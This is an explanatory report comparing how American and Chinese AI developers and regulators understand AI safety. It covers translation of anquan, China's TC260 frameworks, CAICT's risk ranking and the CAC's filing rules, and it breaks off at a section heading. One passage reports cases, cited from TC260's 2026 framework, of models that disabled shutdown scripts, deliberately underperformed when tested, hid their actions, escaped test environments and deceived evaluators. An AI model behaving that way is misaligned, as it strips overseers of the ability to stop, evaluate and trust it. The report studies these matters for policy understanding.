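# Do Western and Chinese AI Developers Share an Understanding of AI Safety?

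## What is being asked, and about whom?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading models. Those in both countries publish safety policies, sign safety pledges and send people to the same conferences, but analysts disagree about whether they mean the same thing by "safety". The answer now matters to diplomats too. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Officials using that channel need some idea of what their counterparts would count as an incident.

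### The dispute

Scott Singer (2025) makes the case for convergence in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, saw a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries on the need for safeguards. The main evidence was a pledge that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which Singer compared with the commitments that mostly Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Both groups promised to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures to keep them secure. Some of the wording was identical. Singer did not consider the two texts equivalent, because the Seoul one centers on red lines that a model must not cross, while the Chinese one has more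 on data security and open-source releases. But Singer gave little weight to differences in phrasing, because Chinese institutions often launch a domestic version of an international idea, in the Party's vocabulary, before they join the international effort.

Red-teaming, the practice at the center of this comparison, means deliberately attacking one's own model to draw out dangerous answers or behavior before the public gets access. The results depend a good deal on what testers look for, and the reply to Singer starts from that point.

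Six months later Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argued that the shared vocabulary had misled Western readers. Under a national standard that China's internet regulator released in March 2025, red-teaming means asking a model a set of questions and checking the answers against a list of risks, headed by violations of the Party's "core socialist values". Ten of the seventeen companies behind the pledge had contributed to that standard, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew what the term meant in China when they signed. Colville concluded that the pledge's "safety and security" probably refers to a Party-led project that puts political security first. He concedes that a number of the listed risks match international ones, that Chinese companies have their own internal benchmarks,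 and that scientists are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risk. Still, no company can legally launch a model in China without satisfying the regulator.

Singer compared companies' promises, while Colville read the rules that a regulator imposes on those companies, so both could be at least partly right. A company could screen its model's answers about Taiwan because the law requires it, and also test whether the model helps with biological weapons because its engineers fear that it might. Whether the two accounts conflict depends on what "understanding" means and whose understanding is meant.

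### The developers and the Chinese institutions

"Western" is a loose label for the first five companies below. Four are American, and the fifth is the London-based laboratory of an American company.

| Developer | Who they are |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco company that makes the Claude models; Dario Amodei is chief executive |
| OpenAI | San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT models |
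| Google DeepMind | Google's AI laboratory, which makes the Gemini models |
| Meta | Owner of Facebook and Instagram; made the Llama models, which anyone could download |
| xAI | Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou company whose downloadable models drew worldwide attention in January 2025 |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models |
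| Z.ai | Beijing company, formerly Zhipu, that makes the GLM models |
| Moonshot | Start-up with Alibaba's backing that makes the Kimi models |
| ByteDance | Developer of TikTok; makes the Doubao chatbot |
| Tencent | Owner of WeChat; makes the Hunyuan models |

The Chinese field includes more than the six developers named here. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which reports work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, adds Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun.

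Five Chinese institutions appear repeatedly in this report. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and lead AI regulator. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must first register it with the CAC, a step known as filing (备案). TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the AI Safety Governance Framework and the main technical standards for AI safety. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding law. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry, announced the 2024 pledge. Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed research laboratory that builds models and studies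 their risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China* and runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models.

The same people turn up in several of these places. AI Safety in China reported that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs TC260's group on AI safety, and that the vice-chairs include an official from CAICT and one from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Frontier risk means severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The committee that writes China's AI safety standards therefore takes advice from both Zhou and the police ministry's researchers, who probably don't all have the same goals for AI safety.

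### Four kinds of agreement

Two developers can share an understanding of AI safety in at least four senses. They can have the same concept of it, list the same dangers, rank those dangers in the same order, or follow the same practices. Agreement in one sense does not guarantee agreement in the others.

A rough test of whether developers share a concept of AI safety is whether they would count the same cases as safety failures. Such cases might include a chatbot that insults the ruling party, or a model that copies itself to an outside server so that nobody can switch it off. Familiar terms can hide differences in meaning, as happens with the neighboring term artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese labs tend to define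 AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work", with nothing conscious or godlike about it. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues suspect that this feeds misunderstanding between Chinese practitioners and parts of the American debate.

Lists of dangers are easier to compare because companies write them down. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a risk policy that names cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Western laboratories' safety policies list similar dangers.

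How a company ranks dangers is harder to see, because the ranking shows in how it divides money, staff and computing power among them, and companies seldom publish those choices. In the summer of 2026 Graylin and colleagues reported that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese labs' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention, and that contacts close to the regulators understood "safety" to mean security and information control. This evidence comes from conversations around one conference, and priorities may have changed by the time DeepSeek's policy came out months later. The policy does not refute the report, however, because a company can list a danger and devote almost no resources to it.

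Practice covers what a company does: which tests it runs, who inside the company can block a release, and what it gives up for the sake of caution. DeepSeek and Anthropic both treat loss of control as a danger, but they differ in practice. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI systems that help to build their own successors, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to work on safeguards (Liu 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Anthropic also keeps its models on servers it controls, while DeepSeek intends to continue releasing open weights.

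Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Liu explains that the download does not include the filters a company runs on its own servers, so DeepSeek's new policy requires it to test, without those filters, any model it plans to release this way. DeepSeek defends openness partly on safety grounds, because it believes that open weights improve transparency and help society defend itself. Graylin and colleagues think that Chinese labs in general are open more for commercial reasons than political ones. On either account, DeepSeek and Anthropic may act differently because they disagree about the remedy or have different businesses, so the difference does not show that they disagree about what the danger is.

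Conversely, labs can adopt the same safety practices without sharing an understanding of safety. Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Such a lab and one whose staff worry deeply about chemical weapons might both train their models to refuse questions about nerve agents, and an outsider who tested only the refusals could not tell the labs apart.

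None of the four senses concerns good intentions. A rival may fully understand a danger and still choose to take the risk. Matt Sheehan, another Carnegie researcher, makes this distinction for talks between the governments in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He thinks dialogue can show each side how well the other grasps the technology and its risks, but not whether the other will act on what it knows.

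### State, company and researcher

Many writers ask what "China" thinks about AI safety. The Chinese government, a Chinese company and its employees may hold three different views, and the same goes for the United States.

A government and its country's AI developers can disagree about safety, and the United States offered an unusually clear example in the autumn of 2026. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that over the summer Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had said publicly that safety might require slower development. Before meeting Xi, President Trump wrote of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and added that this was China's position as well, Lee reports. Trump's position on restraint was therefore closer to Beijing's than to that of the leaders of OpenAI and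 Anthropic. Inferring DeepSeek's beliefs from the Chinese foreign ministry's statements carries a similar risk of error to inferring Anthropic's from the White House's.

The risk is probably smaller in the Chinese case, because the state has more power over companies there, but it is still real. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that the party-state constrains and prods Chinese companies, but that they are not wholly its instruments. Official views within China also differ. In September the foreign ministry dismissed an essay by Amodei supporting a slowdown as "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang point out that the official attacks overwhelmingly concerned what the essay said about China, including its call for tighter controls on chip exports, and hardly addressed the idea of slowing down. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned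 that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. An earlier analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a similar tension between a group of Chinese policy experts who have long warned of catastrophic risk and leaders whose immediate priority was economic growth.

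Companies and their own researchers can differ too. On September 13, 2026, Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level code that runs DeepSeek's models efficiently on chips, published a personal essay that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates long passages of it. Liu expected AI to match that work within a year and described joining a "cruel arms race" for lack of an alternative. Liu fears a future in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for themselves, and trusts Anthropic least. This is a serious fear about advanced AI, but a policy on loss of control ranks the dangers quite differently. DeepSeek neither endorsed the essay nor asked Liu to take it down, so it is evidence of one engineer's views and perhaps those of the many readers who applauded it. American companies also have internal disagreements. According to *The AI arms race has a new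 front* (Thorbecke, 2026), employees are pressing both OpenAI and Anthropic over unreleased models that they reportedly consider too powerful to launch safely.

The public record is thinner for Chinese companies. According to Lawfare, their leaders mostly build products and stay out of debates about how society should handle AI, in a country where the state suppresses dissent. A Chinese chief executive who does not talk about catastrophe may be indifferent or cautious, or may believe such matters belong to the government, and outsiders have little evidence to tell which.

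Developers in both groups disagree among themselves. Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek still releases open weights, while Alibaba has become more closed with certain models, which lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues was a business decision. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, an aim that would worry anyone who thinks self-improving AI could escape control. Leading Chinese scientists also disagree about the risks, and Logogram profiles three of them partly because they take different sides in the field's main disputes. Chinese readers' opinions also vary from one occasion to another. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that a popular technology account earnestly and respectfully summarized an essay on AI's dangers that Amodei published in January 2026. By September, commenters under Liu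 Shengyu's essay were calling Amodei's company "techno-fascist".

Outside experts disagree about how to interpret the Chinese labs. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), a collection of interviews, the economist Martin Chorzempa says that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most observers believe, and admits to being an outlier in this view. Chorzempa adds that these companies see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) to American labs and then build on the results. If that is right, a Chinese lab might do very little safety research and still accept nearly all of the American account of the danger.

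## Does "AI safety" mean the same in Chinese and English?

The Chinese term for AI safety is 人工智能安全. Its last two characters, anquan (安全), can mean either safety or security. In English, safety usually means freedom from accidental harm, while security means protection against someone who intends harm, such as a hacker or a hostile state. Chinese speakers infer the meaning from context, but a translator must choose an English word each time, and the choice affects what English readers think the sentence is about.

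### Safety, security or both

The title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates *anquan* as "security" in the committee's name ("Cybersecurity") and as "safety" in the document's title ("AI Safety"). The framework uses the same word for national security, for a secure supply of chips, and for "safety alignment" (安全对齐), which is training meant to make a model absorb rules of safe conduct. An English reader would probably expect separate documents on those subjects.

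Official English wording has varied too. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, quotes a 2023 Chinese foreign ministry initiative on AI "development, security, and governance" and a Chinese call in July 2025 for a "safety governance framework". The English edition of the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* uses "safety and security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, uses a slash, as in his translation of a CAICT title, "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report". The slash is clumsy, but it preserves the ambiguity of the Chinese.

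CAICT's writing suggests why neither "safety" nor "security" alone fits anquan. In the foreword to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the think tank compares AI anquan with "traditional" network anquan and data anquan, which English speakers call cybersecurity and data security. It finds that AI's risks take more varied forms and that the defenses are still experimental. CAICT seems to regard AI anquan as a new branch of a field in which engineers and regulators have worked for years. Much of the English-language field grew out of the worry that a machine might pursue the wrong goals.

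Translators can also change the emphasis by reordering words. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but in the Chinese name, as given by the Carnegie Endowment, development comes before anquan.

English usage has shifted in the meantime. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Despite its new name, the British institute provides part of the secretariat for the best-known international document on AI safety, the *International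 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report was written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations.

The American government went further in June 2026, with an executive order and a presidential memorandum that, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS), place AI safety and security "firmly within a national security framework". Lee reports that the American name for the new channel between Washington and Beijing is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which contains neither "safety" nor "security".

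After these changes, whether a title says "safety" or "security" is weak evidence of what the writer is worried about. A reader who sees "AI security" in a translation from Chinese may suspect a concern with political control, but in London the same phrase now refers largely to weapons and hackers, the dangers that many Western researchers have in mind when they talk about safety. The threats a writer includes under anquan are better evidence, and in China the Party has a doctrine on what those threats are.

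### Political security as the root

Xi Jinping set out the "overall national security outlook" (总体国家安全观) in April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's National Security Commission. He named eleven fields of security, including military, economic, cultural, information and nuclear security. His formula for the main ones makes the people's security the aim, political security the root, and economic security the base. The National Security Law of 2015 repeats this formula. In Party usage, political security means above all keeping the Communist Party in power and the socialist system in place. Because the other fields are supposed to depend on it, political security takes priority in practice, even though the formula lists the people's security first.

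Under this doctrine, a chatbot that persuades its users that the Party has no right to rule is a threat to anquan in the ordinary sense of the word. An English speaker might call the same chatbot subversive or opinionated, but would be unlikely to call it unsafe.

The doctrine also gives officials a reason to worry about AI that nobody can control. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that an AI system outside human control is also outside the Party's control. China Daily (2025) summarizes a commentary on the CAC's website in which Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab says the national framework is to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. A researcher in San Francisco might care only about humanity's survival and still want the same ability to shut AI systems down.

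The doctrine's influence on the technical documents is less clear. The statement of principles in Framework 3.0 opens with another formula, "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security, which Beijing uses mostly in foreign policy. TC260 then calls for equal weight on development and anquan, and in the next clause makes innovation the "first task" (第一要务). It calls for prompt action on risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. The principles do not single out political security, which comes up later in the document and in the binding rules on content.

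### Three versions of one framework

TC260 published version 1.0 on September 9, 2024, with an official English text. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reprinted it as *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Its stated purpose is to build consensus among governments, companies, researchers and individuals on how to "prevent and defuse AI safety risks". Geopolitechs calls this version a declaration because it set out goals and principles but left the methods for later. It already covered a broad range of dangers, including biased training data, flawed chips, deepfake scams, help with nuclear or biochemical weapons, lost jobs, data centers' electricity use and, at the extreme, an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control.

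The framework's classification of these risks changed more than the risks themselves. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 1.0 covered inherent and application risks, and version 2.0 added "derivative" risks such as harm to employment. Geopolitechs finds all three kinds in version 1.0. Both accounts can be right if version 1.0 included derivative risks without giving them their own category. Either way, self-aware AI was a Chinese regulatory topic by 2024, before DeepSeek was famous and before most of the pledges that Western analysts now discuss.

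Version 2.0 followed on September 15, 2025. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in it and see three areas of growth. The drafters discussed open weights at length for the first time, warning that flaws in a base model would spread to everything built on it and that criminals could train "malicious models" more easily. They also wrote more about work and society, and about catastrophic risks. They warned that terrorists might learn about weapons from a model, and proposed keeping sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of the training set. For runaway systems, they proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

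Hong also read version 2.0 as China "responding to consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good", China Daily reported. If so, the drafters borrowed some of the shared vocabulary, and a skeptic could dismiss the whole document as diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer mostly reject this view. The official English translation and the calls for cooperation suggest a foreign audience, but TC260 released the framework at a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, it had also drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. That makes it better evidence of what Chinese experts think, though they add that it is not binding.

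Developers had some part in the framework. The acknowledgments in version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei, and according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), companies also worked on version 3.0 with two internet regulation research bodies, under the CAC's guidance. These sources don't show which company argued for which paragraph, but a developer such as Alibaba is almost certainly familiar with the list.

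Version 3.0 came out on September 14, 2026, ten days before Xi and Trump met in Washington. Wen sees its main novelty in the treatment of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. In the new edition TC260 also explains its three classes, and derives each from a different view of what AI is:

- As a product of information technology, AI has defects in its models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. These are the inherent risks (内生).
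- As a tool, it is open to mistakes, overuse and malicious use. These are the application risks (应用).
- As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it disturbs social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control. These are the risks that TC260 calls 衍生, literally "derived".

The official English translation uses two different words for the last class of risks. Its table of contents calls them "secondary" in the chapter on dangers and "derivative" in the chapter on remedies. "Secondary" is the worse choice because it can also mean "less important" in English, a sense the Chinese term doesn't have. An English reader could wrongly conclude that TC260 considers AI escaping human control a minor issue.

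TC260 does not treat political content as a separate class of risk. Among the inherent risks, it warns twice that a model may produce "illegal information" (违法信息), once because an attacker's prompts have got past its guardrails and once because its training data contained false or biased material. In Chinese internet rules, that phrase covers a range of banned content, including attempts to subvert state power. The application risks begin with agents, robots and cyberattacks. If the order of the chapters reflected importance, politics would rank well down the list.

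Control of politically sensitive content is still central to the AI rules that Chinese companies must obey. Sheehan and Singer describe it as the main force behind China's binding AI regulation so far, and they expected this to continue. They also describe the Party's focus on "information content risks" as unwavering in version 2.0 of TC260's voluntary framework. That framework covers the widest range of dangers, but the standard that a chatbot must satisfy before launch puts political content first.

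### Loss of control in the Chinese texts

The Chinese term 失控 means "loss of control," but Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese writing had no established definition of the term for AI. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the entry, defines a system as out of control if it does not operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

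The first half of that definition is broad enough to include a chatbot giving a wrong train time, which is not what people intended. The usual English sense of the term would not include this, because the operator can still correct the chatbot or switch it off. The second half of the definition is close to the English sense.

Li's examples show how broadly the Chinese word can be used. In one, version 2.0 describes terrorists learning from a model how to build nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons as a 失控 of "knowledge and capabilities". Western laboratories call this misuse and treat it separately from loss of control, because a person is directing the model toward harm. When a Chinese official warns of 失控 without saying more, an American listener may think of a model acting without human direction while the official is thinking of terrorists using one to build weapons.

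Translation also adds some confusion. In version 2.0, TC260 introduced a principle on "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", and promised in Chinese to guard strictly against 失控风险 (loss-of-control risks) that threaten human survival. The English text that Li quotes translates these as "uncontrolled risks", which could be risks of any kind. In the weapons passage, the Chinese warning is about what may happen if controls are not effective, but the English has "Without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning. The English wording alone is therefore not a sound basis for arguments about Chinese intentions.

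TC260 rewrote the principle in 2026. TC260 now begins it with agents whose behavior gets out of control, which it calls a prominent risk, and asks for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The principle no longer mentions value alignment or human survival, although human survival still appears elsewhere in the principles among the things to protect. Both versions end with a promise to keep AI under human control at all times. TC260 had cases to describe by September 2026, so it more likely made the change because the problem had become practical than because it was retreating from talk of extinction.

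TC260 describes several cases in a box on unexpected autonomous behavior. Some models, told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued the task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Still others escaped their test environments through a flaw in the setup and entered real outside systems. In the main text, TC260 attributes unreliable safeguards partly to insufficient alignment during training, and warns of models that acquire permissions and resources without authorization, deceive their evaluators and conceal their true abilities. Western safety researchers worry about the same behaviors and explain them in much the same way. This is the strongest textual evidence that the two sides share a concept, because the drafters describe how the failure works as well as naming it.

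The Chinese word for "alignment" is still used in discussing both models that resist shutdown and models that repeat banned content. According to the section on data, bad training material can disturb a model's alignment with values (价值观对齐) and lead it to produce illegal information. English-speaking developers also use "alignment" for more than one thing, including politeness and the refusal of dangerous requests, but they do not normally include obedience to a state's rules on political speech.

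In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI "has already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating tendency, with models that optimize and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what people can foresee and control. In the summary that The Korea Times printed with Thorbecke's (2026) column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the framework warns that AI "may show" such a trend. The Chinese text presents the tendency as already visible and only its future course as uncertain. The passage is brief, and the preface proposes no limit on self-improvement.

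### The Chinese list beside the international one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a useful comparison, though not a purely Western one. China has a nominee on its advisory panel, a Concordia AI researcher belongs to the writing group, and two Tsinghua professors are senior advisers. But the companies that reviewed it include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and no major Chinese developer, so it probably reflects how Western laboratories talk about AI safety more closely than how Chinese ones do.

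Bengio and colleagues also divide risks into three classes, covering eight dangers, but they sort them by whether the harm comes about through malicious use, malfunction or systemic effects on society. TC260 sorts risks by whether they lie in the technology, its use or its wider consequences. The two schemes are roughly parallel, but they can classify the same danger differently. Bengio and colleagues count a model that deceives its testers as a malfunction, while TC260 puts the deceptive behavior among the inherent risks and a final escape from human control among the derived ones.

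The table combines the three Chinese versions, since the drafters of each built on the one before.

| Danger | Chinese frameworks | International report, 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Easier attacks, outdated defenses, attacks that agents begin themselves (3.0) | Malicious use | Both |
| Biological and chemical weapons | "Loss of control" over weapons knowledge, with nuclear and missile weapons added (2.0) | Malicious use | Both, under different names |
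| Loss of human control | Unexpected model behavior; escape from human control (3.0) | Malfunction | Both |
| Wrong or unreliable output | "Hallucination" and weak robustness (3.0) | Malfunction: "reliability challenges" | Both, under different names |
| Scams and deepfakes | Deepfake content that misleads or defrauds (1.0) | Malicious use: AI-generated content and crime | Both |
| Manipulation of people | Emotional dependence on humanlike machines, and manipulation by them (3.0) | Malicious use: influence and manipulation | Partial |
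| Lost jobs | Falling demand for traditional labor (2.0) | Systemic | Both |
| Dependence on AI | Weaker independent learning, research and creativity (2.0) | Systemic: "human autonomy" | Both, under different names |
| Bias and privacy | Inherent (3.0) | Outside the scope, though the 2025 edition covered them | Chinese list only |
| "Illegal information" | Inherent (3.0) | No heading | Chinese list only |
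| Foreign export controls on chips and software | Inherent (3.0) | No heading | Chinese list only |

Each of the eight dangers in the international report has at least a partial counterpart in the Chinese frameworks. The Chinese list is longer, and its extra entries are missing from the report for different reasons. The 2026 report leaves out bias and privacy because it narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, so their absence doesn't show disagreement about whether they matter. Illegal information is missing because the category depends on Chinese law. It can include an accurate answer about a forbidden subject, whereas the nearest heading in the international report, influence and manipulation, covers attempts to sway people's beliefs.

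The entry on export controls is the strangest to Western readers. TC260 describes "individual countries" using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services, and lists this under the same heading as faulty components. Amodei, who leads Anthropic, called for tighter chip controls in his essay on a slowdown, so the Chinese framework treats a policy he supports as a risk to AI safety. This direct contradiction results from the breadth of anquan, and translating the word differently would not remove it.

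The Chinese frameworks would count both of the earlier test cases as safety failures: the model that copies itself to an outside server and the chatbot that attacks the Party's rule. The international report covers only the first. As written, the Chinese concept includes most of the Western one and adds to it. A Chinese engineer and an American one could understand each other perfectly well when discussing the self-copying model but disagree about whether the chatbot is a safety issue.

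### From a shared list to a shared ranking

Sheehan and Singer regard the ranking of the nearly thirty risks as a key open question about version 2.0, and one Chinese institution has given a fairly direct answer. In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report that proposed to rank risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology involved. AI Safety in China summarizes the results:

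| Priority | Kind of risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe dangers that already appear in current systems | High severity and likelihood |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Lower severity, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high severity, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
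| Low | Applications still at the trial stage, or threats of limited scope | Little present danger |

CAICT rated the possible harm from loss of control as very severe and asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But it ranked the danger below chatbots leaking information, which few people at Anthropic would do. The report also left out biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, though CAICT's president had stressed those dangers in public. It noted that foreign evaluations tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

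CAICT's ranking depends on a judgment about likelihood, and the facts behind that judgment have changed. Its own rule gives high priority to severe dangers that appear in existing systems. Ten months later, TC260 described models that resist shutdown and break into real systems. Those incidents fall short of a general intelligence that nobody can stop, so CAICT could keep its old rating for that extreme case, but under its rule the milder forms should have moved up. The disagreement of 2025 may have been more about timing than values, and such disagreements can fade as evidence comes in.

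CAICT's tests have since moved in that direction. AI Safety in China reports that in February 2026 CAICT added a section on frontier safety to its AI Safety Benchmark, covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This is limited evidence of a lasting shift, because similar topics have dropped out of the benchmark before. Ding found in ChinAI that the original version of April 2024 included items on an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", but that the update a year later reported results only on hallucination.

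The most senior statement came from Xi, in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin writes that it contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically for AI. Xi had raised a similar alarm at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing, while Xi gave it a prominent place along with a call for an early warning system.

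Arcesati doubts that Xi meant what Western researchers mean. Chinese policy has long required AI to be "controllable" (可控), a word that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech appeared to use human control in an even broader sense, to mean preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. Arcesati finds it unclear from the speech and other signals whether China's leaders worry about alignment. The one hint that they do is that Xi distinguished "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生), which might indicate concern about flaws in the models themselves.

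The clue is weaker than it looks, because 内生 and 衍生 are the names of two of TC260's classes. Xi or a speechwriter may have borrowed the regulator's terms, and the inherent (内生) class covers hallucination, bias, illegal information and interrupted chip supplies as well as misaligned models. Version 3.0, published two months after the speech, is clearer evidence because it discusses alignment failures by name and in detail. It shows what the regulator's experts understand, but not what Xi understood in July or how the leadership weighs misalignment against the other risks in the same class.

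Lu thinks the new emphasis might be strategic or opportunistic, since companies with models near the frontier have more to gain from reassuring foreign customers. Lu also notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Other evidence is also mixed. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. But TC260's 2025 guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says the government had moved AI safety much higher on its agenda but had not "made up their mind on what they think of it".

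Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, so their report offers no Western ranking to compare with CAICT's. The best evidence of Chinese developers' priorities is still informal. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written after Anthropic's Mythos model had revived talk of cooperation, lists the concerns of people in the Chinese industry: American chip restrictions, the filing of models with the regulator, content compliance, rules for humanlike AI companions, and copyright in training data. Most of these are matters on which a government can quickly stop a company from doing business, so the list may reflect the companies' circumstances as much as their beliefs.

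## What limits does the Chinese state put on AI models?

The filing and content rules that worry Chinese AI companies come from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government bodies issued in July 2023. The Measures took effect on August 15.

### From training to filing

The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public there are exempt. A Chinese laboratory therefore needs no permission under these rules to train a model, however capable, and a service sold only abroad appears to fall outside them. Once a company plans to serve the Chinese public, though, the rules also cover how it trains the model.

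A provider must use training data from lawful sources and try to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Its service must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that the law forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, attacks on the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful falsehoods. The article that sets these content rules also covers discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and people's health, which have little to do with the Party.

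A company that provides an AI model is legally responsible, as the producer, for what the model writes. If a chatbot gives an illegal answer, the company must stop it, correct the problem (by retraining the model, for example) and report the matter to the authorities. Officials can require the company to explain its training data, labeling rules and algorithms. They can also suspend the service in serious cases or if the company refuses to fix a violation.

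The filing requirement applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Companies must also carry out a security assessment before launch. In 2024, 238 services completed the process, according to a CAC figure cited by Pan and Xu (2026) in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

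The CAC also checks models after launch. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". Pan and Xu quote the CAC's public report, which says that the company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and that the security firm 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### What the standard requires

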